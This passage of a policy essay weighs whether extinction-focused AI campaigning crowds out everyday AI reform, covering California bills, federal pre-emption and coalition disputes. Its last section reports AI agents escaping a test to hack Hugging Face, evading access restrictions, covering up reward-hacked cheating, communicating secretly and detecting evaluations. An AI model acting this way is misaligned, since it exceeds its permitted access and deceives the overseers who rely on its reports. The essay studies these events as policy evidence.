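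Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a crisis-referral procedure, tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and remind children to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using such chatbots, supported the bill. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after amendments weakened the bill, and preferred AB 1064, a stricter bill by Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying that it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

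On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. Organized labor backed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules on Firing, Disciplining Workers Passed in California* (2025), and Law360 reports that business groups opposed it. Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools, according to HR Dive. A year earlier, he had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models.

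### One senator, two agendas

In 2026 McNerney pursued both causes, while politicians in Washington argued over whether to override state AI laws. His SB 947, which the legislature passed and sent to Newsom, revived the No Robo Bosses Act in a narrower form. It would bar employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline someone. If an employer relied primarily on AI for such a decision, a person would have to review and corroborate it, and the worker could ask to see the data behind it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the employer would also have to notify the worker. The bill doesn't cover hiring or promotion.

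McNerney's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for checking AI models. A state agency will approve "independent verification organizations", which must have relevant expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. McNerney justified the law by saying that powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). An early draft would have given companies that passed these checks a defense in some injury lawsuits. That could have helped the existential-risk agenda at the expense of families suing over chatbots, but his office's summary of the final law mentions no such protection.

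AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the bill, which Newsom signed together with SB 813, sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says the standards cover audits required under any state law. An auditor could therefore examine a hiring tool for bias or a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

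These two laws are examples of the complementary tools described earlier, since trained and trustworthy auditors would help both agendas. But assessment is voluntary under SB 813. The registry will do more for everyday reform if the legislature requires audits of hiring software, which it has so far declined to do.

The table compares the California bills, apart from the 17 that Newsom signed in 2024.

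| Bill | Outcome | Main requirement | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and a way to shut down the largest models | Existential risk |
| AB 2930 | No final vote, 2024 | Checks for discrimination by automated decision tools | Everyday reform |
| SB 53 | Law, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Existential risk |
| SB 243 | Law, 2025 | Crisis procedures and protection for children using companion chatbots | Everyday reform |
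| AB 1064 | Vetoed, 2025 | No companion chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Everyday reform |
| SB 7 | Vetoed, 2025 | Limits on AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and firing | Everyday reform |
| SB 947 | Passed by the legislature, 2026 | A human role in decisions to fire or discipline | Everyday reform |
| SB 813 | Law, 2026 | Voluntary independent assessment of AI models | Mainly existential risk |
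| AB 1405 | Law, 2026 | Registry and standards for AI auditors | Both |

A bill's demands on companies seem to have mattered more than its agenda. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then signed a lighter bill on the same subject. On a single day, he vetoed a strict bill on companion chatbots and signed a milder one. European lawmakers similarly postponed the duties that would have been expensive for thousands of companies.

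SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 947 also passed in the final hours of the same legislative session, which suggests that the calendar had room for both agendas.

### What might have passed instead

The three bills of 2026 are still a weak test, because a list of failed bills leaves out those that nobody had time to write. McNerney's office might have produced a stronger SB 947, one that included hiring, if it hadn't also been working on SB 813. But the legislature had already passed his bill covering hiring in 2025. The governor didn't sign it, and more staff time would have done little to change that. The limit on bills wasn't an obstacle either, since California lets each legislator introduce 35 in a two-year session.

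Political capital may be scarcer than time. A governor who has just angered an industry by signing one bill may try to placate it by vetoing the next, and Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53. This could explain the AB 1064 veto, because large technology companies had an interest in both that bill and SB 53. It explains the SB 7 veto less well, because that bill's opponents included employers of every kind, and a shop owner who uses scheduling software gains nothing from lenient regulation of OpenAI. If Newsom was trading bills, he may equally have signed SB 53 because he planned to veto the others.

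It is similarly unclear what European negotiators would have done in 2023 if they hadn't spent the last weeks of talks arguing about general-purpose models. They might have simplified the high-risk duties, so that companies needed fewer standards and had less reason to demand a delay. Or they might have spent the time arguing about police use of facial recognition, another of the hardest subjects in the talks.

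Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing states. Dozens of American legislatures have considered rules on automated hiring decisions, and only a few have also debated a major bill on catastrophic risk. If hiring bills with similar support stalled more often in states that were also debating catastrophic risk, that would support the distraction claim. The comparison would have to account for the size of each state's technology industry, because companies are likely to lobby hardest in states where politicians propose the most AI rules. Interviews with the staff who draft these bills would also help, since they know which ones they put aside.

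Researchers would also have to look beyond legislatures. New rules from California's civil rights regulator that apply the state's discrimination law to hiring software took effect in October 2025, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 7. A count of bills would include the veto, a defeat for everyday reform, but not the rules, which gave job applicants some protection.

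## The dispute among existential-risk campaigners over broad alliances

A legislator like McNerney can pursue the two agendas in separate bills, but a campaign group has to decide whom to work with, what to ask for and which compromises to accept. Some people who fear extinction from AI think a campaign will achieve little on that risk if it also takes on unfair loans, deepfakes and children's apps. This version of the distraction claim is less familiar, and its supporters mostly make it to one another.

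### What "AI safety" should mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in 2024 to people using "AI safety" for every kind of harm from AI. He wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," he said in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024). He also guessed, without giving evidence, that bias researchers were broadening the term on purpose to end efforts to prevent extinction.

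Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023. Both histories are partly right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential 2016 research agenda that concerned accidents caused by poor design in general, while Yudkowsky's institute used the term for the danger from future systems.

The practical worry was that conservatives would come to take "AI safety" to mean "woke AI". Albergotti shared this worry and compared a broad definition of AI safety to making America's workplace-safety agency responsible for discrimination and carbon emissions as well. But a broad definition doesn't require a single agency to handle everything it covers. "Public health", for example, includes both vaccines and clean water, and different officials oversee them.

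Part of the worry came true. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, as British ministers had done with theirs. He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The censorship complaint fits Yudkowsky's fear, since it concerns what chatbots may say, not extinction, but the objection to regulation would have applied whatever the institute was called.

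Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition of AI safety with two tests. A good definition should explain why the accepted kinds of AI safety research belong together, and using it should help reduce harm. Philosophical work on whether machines would seek power has little in common with software that detects unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI. A definition limited to catastrophe would marginalize work on bias and privacy, and one limited to engineering methods would exclude the philosophical work.

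Yudkowsky could challenge them on the second test. If a broad name makes half of Congress stop listening, it increases harm and is a bad name by their own standard. Polling could test whether it has that effect. Their definition also covers less of everyday reform than it seems to, because they treat justice for people AI has already hurt as a separate goal from preventing harm, while families who sue chatbot companies usually want both.

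Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people who mean deepfakes should say deepfakes. This would avoid most of the confusion, and it wouldn't stop groups with different concerns from working together.

### One demand, many members

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *Keep the Coalition Large* responds to people who had suggested opposing AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons, because the message would be simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea because they want supporters who disagree about AI art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools, and they think requiring agreement on a long list of issues would break up the coalition. They encourage people to work on those other problems separately.

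Their model is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as a terrible threat, but they set up a direct communications line and cooperated on nonproliferation because nuclear war endangered both. The example is less helpful to a small non-profit, which has no arsenal to bargain with and has to give a teachers' union some other reason to spend its members' time on superintelligence.

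Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a broad membership and a narrow demand. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post, is stricter about what campaigners say in public. It argues that if an astronomer found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, but posted constantly about zoning between television appearances, people would begin to doubt the warning. The post accepts that campaigners must argue about licensing, chips and treaties, but recommends that they keep quiet about housing, immigration and the Middle East. It also recommends that organizations stay nonpartisan, that prominent people keep their other causes private, and that the movement look for champions in both parties.

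The title could mislead because the second cause it refers to is unrelated politics rather than harm from chatbots. A campaigner could follow all of this advice and still support a child-safety bill.

The post's main evidence is climate change, which divided Americans by party even though the campaign's message was about everyone's children. The post blames this division on industry spending, remedies that already appealed to the left, and activists who weighed in on every other cause. If the first two caused most of the division, activists wouldn't have prevented much of it by staying silent on other issues such as zoning. AI companies can also pay for opposition, and regulating them will sound left-wing to some voters whatever campaigners post online.

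Readers of the post disagreed about whether safety advocates should work with the left. One argued that advocates had harmed themselves by avoiding it, because many, lacking the left's suspicion of commercial motives, had gone to work for AI companies. Another replied that Republicans were in power and that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, a view that is hard to reconcile with warnings that AI is too capable.

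### Joining other people's fights

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead for broad alliances. In March 2026 a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The essay cites a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the campaign group Humans First, argues that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money. He thinks AI safety needs allies who can bring votes and members, and that these allies would turn out to protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

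John Sherman, who runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now, worries most about extinction but wants campaigners to approach the subject by "side roads." In his example, an Ohio father is uneasy about AI at work, a data center is being built near the school, and nobody knows what his teenager is doing on ChatGPT. The hope is that such a family will come to see loss of control over AI as a larger version of what already bothers them. That may happen, but the essay gives no evidence that people who get involved because of a data center later join campaigns about superintelligence.

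Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the reverse. He thinks a movement that campaigned on every AI issue would drop extinction risk from any law it helped pass, and that demands that draw crowds don't always make good policy. He considers the safety community's main assets to be its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and thinks a clumsy mass campaign could ruin both.

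Sherman's career gives that last point some support. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the language. But his mistake was in tone, and a campaigner who talked only about extinction could have made it too.

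### When extra demands add votes

Part of this disagreement is about how many votes each kind of alliance can gather. Imagine a legislature of 100 members, in which 40 want limits on the most powerful AI models, 45 want stronger protection for children, and 20 want both. A bill needs 51 votes. Its backers have 20 if they accept only people who agree with both demands, but 65 if the two groups trade votes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the first outcome, and McCoy hopes for the second.

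Which outcome occurs depends on how much each group dislikes the other's demand. Of the 65, 45 want only one of the two measures. If 15 of those 45 refuse to vote for the other, the total falls to 50 and the bill fails. Polarization would lose the bill votes in this way, since a conservative who fears superintelligence may not vote for anything that looks like part of a progressive package.

An outside party can also break up a trade. An AI company that fears limits on its models could offer to stop opposing the child-safety measure if it goes forward alone. That measure already has 45 supporters and would need only six more, so its backers could accept the offer and abandon the trade. Child-safety groups could be abandoned in the same way, but the supporters of model limits are the more obvious target because they have only 40 votes.

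Joint demands can also fail to reduce existential risk. A moratorium on new data centers in one state would please neighbors worried about their electricity bills and might appeal to people who fear superintelligence, but the developer could train the same model in another state. Preventing that would take something closer to the international limits on training that MIRI proposes, which the neighbors did not ask for.

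### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law. Opponents of the AI provision included attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, unions, children's groups and organizations worried about extreme risk.

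Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, nearly split them. Her state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. At the end of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on both subjects, provided they didn't burden AI too heavily. Critics said this condition made the exemptions nearly worthless, and she withdrew from the deal about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

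The Blackburn compromise is the kind of deal single-issue campaigners warn about. It offered everyday reformers some of what they wanted but did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk. The alliance survived mainly because the offer to children's advocates and musicians was poor. The final margin also exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

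Neither group had to compromise its agenda to win, because each was defending its own state laws and they needed to agree only that states should be allowed to write them. Within four months California had enacted SB 53, on the most powerful models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, both of which the moratorium would have threatened. Campaigners for SB 53 were therefore helped by people whose concern had been singers and teenagers.

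### A bargain over state laws

The administration tried again to curb state AI laws. In a November 2025 letter opposing a new moratorium and a planned executive order, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) defended both SB 53 and state rules on mental-health chatbots. President Trump signed the order on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

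Everyday reform then suffered the clearest loss. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The pressure came from xAI and the administration, and nothing suggests that campaigners against extinction had traded the old law away.

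The fight in Congress then centered on Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On 21 May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other organizations wrote to urge her to abandon the talks. The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, which both work on extreme risk, signed with a teachers' union, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Public Citizen. The letter defended laws on deepfake pornography and products designed for children, but didn't mention extinction, loss of control or state laws on the most powerful models.

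The Future of Life Institute made a real but small concession when it lent its name to a letter that covered other people's concerns and left out its own. It could still make its own case elsewhere, and a letter about superintelligence would probably have attracted fewer parents' groups.

Trahan and Obernolte released a draft anyway on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including laws on the most powerful models and California's rule requiring developers to describe their training data, which everyday reformers had wanted.

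The draft offered existential-risk campaigners federal rules on their main concern, but its pre-emption of state law went partly against their allies' interests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but rejected the pre-emption, saying that states had done far more for child safety and consumers. He also thought the draft was too weak on advanced AI, so loyalty to allies was probably not his only reason.

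### The price of the FRONTIER Act

The two sponsors narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. States would keep their rules on children, privacy, consumer protection and how people use AI. The largest developers would have to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new federal official.

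Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill, according to the *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its main objection disappeared once the laws it cared about were safe. It then called for binding rules on the most powerful models before and after release, even though a single-issue campaigner might have expected it to lose interest.

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Encode AI's general counsel called the new version "very much a step in the right direction" but said important problems remained. Leicht, who is skeptical of broad movements, thought it was a good bill. He had feared that joint campaigning would push catastrophic risk out of the text, but it was the bill's main subject.

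The existential-risk side now stood to lose more, because the state laws most exposed to the narrower bill were those on extreme risk, such as SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override these laws at once, while the federal system of auditors would take years to build. It adds that the pre-emption had no end date and that loose drafting might also override laws protecting patients and consumers. The group had campaigned alongside Encode AI against pre-emption that spring, so the bill divided safety advocates from one another more than from everyday reformers.

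The value of the exchange depends largely on how soon federal audits start working. If they work within a year, they would be an improvement on SB 53, which does not require audits. If they take four years, and advanced AI is as close as some of these campaigners believe, the country could go through the most dangerous period with fewer enforceable rules than it has now.

The bill may soon require them to give up less. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Both agendas would gain more from this version, but the bill could lose its Republican co-author.

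That makes polarization an immediate problem. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up to 31 and 11 more than Democrats will have. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and this bill would not meet that description.

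But Republicans are not united behind him. Chip Roy, a staunch conservative from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wants Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This division would let supporters of each agenda pursue their laws in different legislatures, which would reduce competition for legislative time.

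Fiefia had earlier combined both agendas in one Utah bill, which would have required safety plans for powerful models and protection plans for children who use chatbots. A state House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The combination evidently didn't deter the committee's Republicans.

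### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Its only demand was a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, also signed. It is hard to imagine all of them accepting a list of demands on chatbots, policing and copyright.

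People could support the single demand for different reasons. The statement's short introduction mentioned people losing their economic role, freedom, dignity and control, as well as national security and extinction, so someone could sign out of concern for workers or civil liberties without thinking extinction likely. Appealing to more than survival lets campaigners reach people like Sherman's Ohio family without adding a policy for each of their worries.

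It also leaves room for misunderstanding. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed, complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Chatbots far short of superintelligence can do all of that, and would remain legal under the prohibition.

Everyday reformers who signed gave up very little, because signing takes a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to drop another campaign. They also got none of their own demands into the text. The introduction opened with the claim that AI tools could bring health and prosperity, which some critics of today's products would dispute. The existential-risk side gave up detail, since the statement included no limit on computing power, no inspectors and no penalty, all of which MIRI's proposed treaty would need.

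That vagueness probably helped the list grow, but it means nobody has yet tested the alliance with an offer, as the Blackburn compromise tested the opponents of the moratorium. For example, a government might propose a ban that exempted its own military. Some supporters who signed for national security reasons could accept that, but it would defeat the purpose for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

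## The warnings and incidents of 2026

The people who signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025 were warning about the future. A year later they could also cite an incident in which AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. The distraction argument of 2023 returned at about the same time, along with polls that can be used to check part of it.

### From July to December

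Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also breached the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests.

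On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

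On 8 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

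Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate globally. He also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) complained that Amodei had nevertheless published a plan to keep building. The complaint is accurate, since Amodei proposed slowing development rather than stopping it, as MIRI's proposed treaty would.

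The federal government did little that autumn. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and President Trump favored fast development. In November, Representative Trahan outlined the FRONTIER Act, which addressed one of Coxon's main worries, AI systems that help build new ones, but the act was still a proposal in December.

OpenAI's first pause came three weeks before the resignation, so it was a response to the break-in, not to the public alarm that Coxon set off.

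### Loss of control or poor security?

Social media feeds and GPT-4o were weak evidence about loss of control because neither did anything to avoid correction. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, communicated in secret, broke instructions and covered up their cheating. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on Coxon's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the summer's attacks as showing that AI systems can adopt malicious goals and try to hide them. Coxon feared that systems able to improve themselves might refuse orders, and he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

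He also found monitoring harder than before. In The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he says models now routinely detect evaluations and take this into account when answering, which would make good test results less reassuring.

The warnings and incidents made the danger more believable and more urgent to people who already feared loss of control. In the earlier example of two grants, moving the date by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people from 2042 to about 2029 makes a year's delay almost five times as harmful to the risk work. The break-in alone hardly justifies such a large change, because hacking a company during a hacking test is a much narrower achievement than doing every task better than people. The break-in is better evidence of how capable agents behave when their training has gone wrong.

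The Breakthrough Journal, a magazine long skeptical of environmental warnings about technology, published the other interpretation. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see a series of ordinary mistakes. During training, the models sometimes cheated without anyone noticing and were rewarded for it, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards used in its commercial products. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades.

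On this account, the lesson is to fix how the models are trained and to secure the tests. The two writers compare the episode to test flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. They add that every prominent incident so far has involved models in training or testing, not released products with reasonable safeguards.

Their explanation of the cause is close to what alignment researchers believe. Rewarding a model for cheating that nobody noticed is the same kind of error as rewarding GPT-4o for flattery. The two groups disagree about whether good security would be enough if the error remained. Suppose each test has one chance in 1,000 of ending in a serious escape. A developer that runs 1,000 such tests has a 63% chance of at least one escape. If better security cuts the risk per test to one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1%, which is a strong argument for better security.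 But more capable agents may find weaknesses that this generation missed, so the developer would have to keep improving its defenses just to stay at 1%.

The comparison with test flights is also imperfect. A prototype aircraft usually endangers its crew and perhaps the people below, and the manufacturer can plan for all of them. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Many proposed chatbot laws would check products only when they go on sale. Such a law wouldn't have prevented the break-in, which happened before any release. People who hope that child-safety rules will grow into protection against larger dangers would need to extend those rules to private testing.

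The summer gave some support to Richards and colleagues, who had argued in 2023 that society could wait because people would get chances to intervene. This was one such chance, since the failure was visible, it caused no known harm to ordinary people, and the company stopped to repair its controls. But such chances help only if people learn enough from them, and less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent had got past a restriction.

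The *Breakthrough Journal* writers think extinction is the wrong standard and want analysts to examine the specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They criticize a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everybody, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Bostrom's argument about permanence would still put extinction first. But someone who counts only the people alive today has good reason to side with the *Breakthrough Journal* writers, since a war that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction by that count and may be much more likely.

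They are less persuasive when they call misalignment incoherent. They object that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a biological weapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website. Those are different failures, but a developer can want to prevent both, just as an employer can want staff who won't commit crimes, whether on request or on their own initiative.

### Sincere, cynical or mistaken

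The autumn warnings also revived the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction for their own benefit. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has imposed this story on everyone else, although he thinks its leaders now seem to believe it. He complains that journalists covered Coxon's and Hubinger's claims at length but hardly asked where the ideas came from. This criticism is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how civilizations collapse. But Ball also cites earlier warnings from the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who weren't selling AI.

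Alexander replied to a stronger version of the suspicion in October. He lists three supposed motives: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use, and to win rules that only a few large companies could meet. He argues that all three are false because researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. He also points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology.

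This is good evidence that Amodei isn't pretending. Coxon is even harder for cynics to explain. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also said he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, which someone who wanted to damage the company would probably have left out.

Alexander has shown less about the effects of the warnings. A sincere warning can still come with a self-serving remedy, and it can take up as much news coverage as an insincere one.

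Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a position between the two camps. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. They think the people who warn about extinction are sincere but wrong, and that these warnings are bad for AI safety. In their view, AI mainly amplifies existing dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. They argue that policymakers who treat a problem like biological weapons as a matter of alignment will choose the wrong remedy, when they should be making society more resilient.

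Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety camp on several points. They credit it with showing how little governments spend on preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report estimating that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 expert panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the possibility of AI agents disrupting the whole internet deserves study.

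But the pandemic example weakens their complaint. For a decade, experts issued sober, well-supported warnings and asked for modest spending, and governments mostly ignored them. Frightening people about extinction may work no better, but a campaigner who has seen calm warnings fail has some reason to try more alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say they understand the temptation.

### The break-in and the resignation in the news

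On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the business professor Ethan Mollick said that the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention". Mills (2026) interviewed him about his new book in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick accepted that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he was also worried about many things that were already going to happen. He wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and ways for schools to benefit from AI as a tutor without the damage it is doing to them.

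The interview provides a little evidence for each side. The first question was about extinction, as Mollick might have predicted, but most of the rest was about jobs, schools and managers.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more specific claim that the summer's hacks produced a scattering of headlines, while Coxon's resignation got far more attention. They don't give a count of articles, but paddo put Coxon's post at 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's well-known post about his resignation from OpenAI. That would give Leike about six million. Views on X include people who scrolled past and people who saw a post several times, so they are a poor measure of how many people read it, and an even poorer measure of newspaper or television coverage.

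If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the coverage, the risk of extinction may have been only part of the cause. They point out that people in the safety field were already anxious, and eager to talk to journalists once something newsworthy happened. They also think the public was struck to learn that executives who believe AI might kill everyone were still racing to build it. The second explanation makes this partly a story about corporate conduct, which reformers of everyday technology also care about.

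Both events in this comparison also fall on the same side of the debate. The break-in is evidence about cyberattacks and loss of control, not about biased hiring or addictive apps. It got its few headlines by August, so the September resignation can't have taken them away. The resignation may have brought the break-in to new readers. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report about Coxon, explains what the agents did to Hugging Face, though it wrongly says there were thousands of them. The *Straits Times* poll report also describes the attack shortly before mentioning Coxon's departure.

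Coxon also cited the Hugging Face attack in his thread, which Dalmacija Danas printed in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He wrote that such attacks had made agreements on pace between American AI companies more feasible, but he was less hopeful about a global race.

Narayanan's complaint that the media favor extinction over better-supported concerns doesn't contradict his earlier retreat from the distraction argument, which wasn't about news coverage. But if journalists wrote about extinction instead of something else, that would still be a form of displacement. The best test would be to sort AI news stories from the months before and after 8 September by subject. Until somebody does that, the claim about coverage is an informed impression.

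### Worried but voting on something else

Polls can show whether the warnings changed what the public worries about, although most measured fear rather than priorities. In mid-September the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, for Politico, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines gave the combined figure of 63%, but only 37% chose one of the top two answers. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue.

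SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. This poll can't be compared directly with the one that used the phrase "moderate risk", so the two don't establish a sharp rise. A person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Reuters and Ipsos did repeat a question, and the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With a September sample of 1,277, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

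The same Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, which is a large share for a technology story. If that attention had crowded out other subjects, AI should have risen on the list of issues people consider most important.

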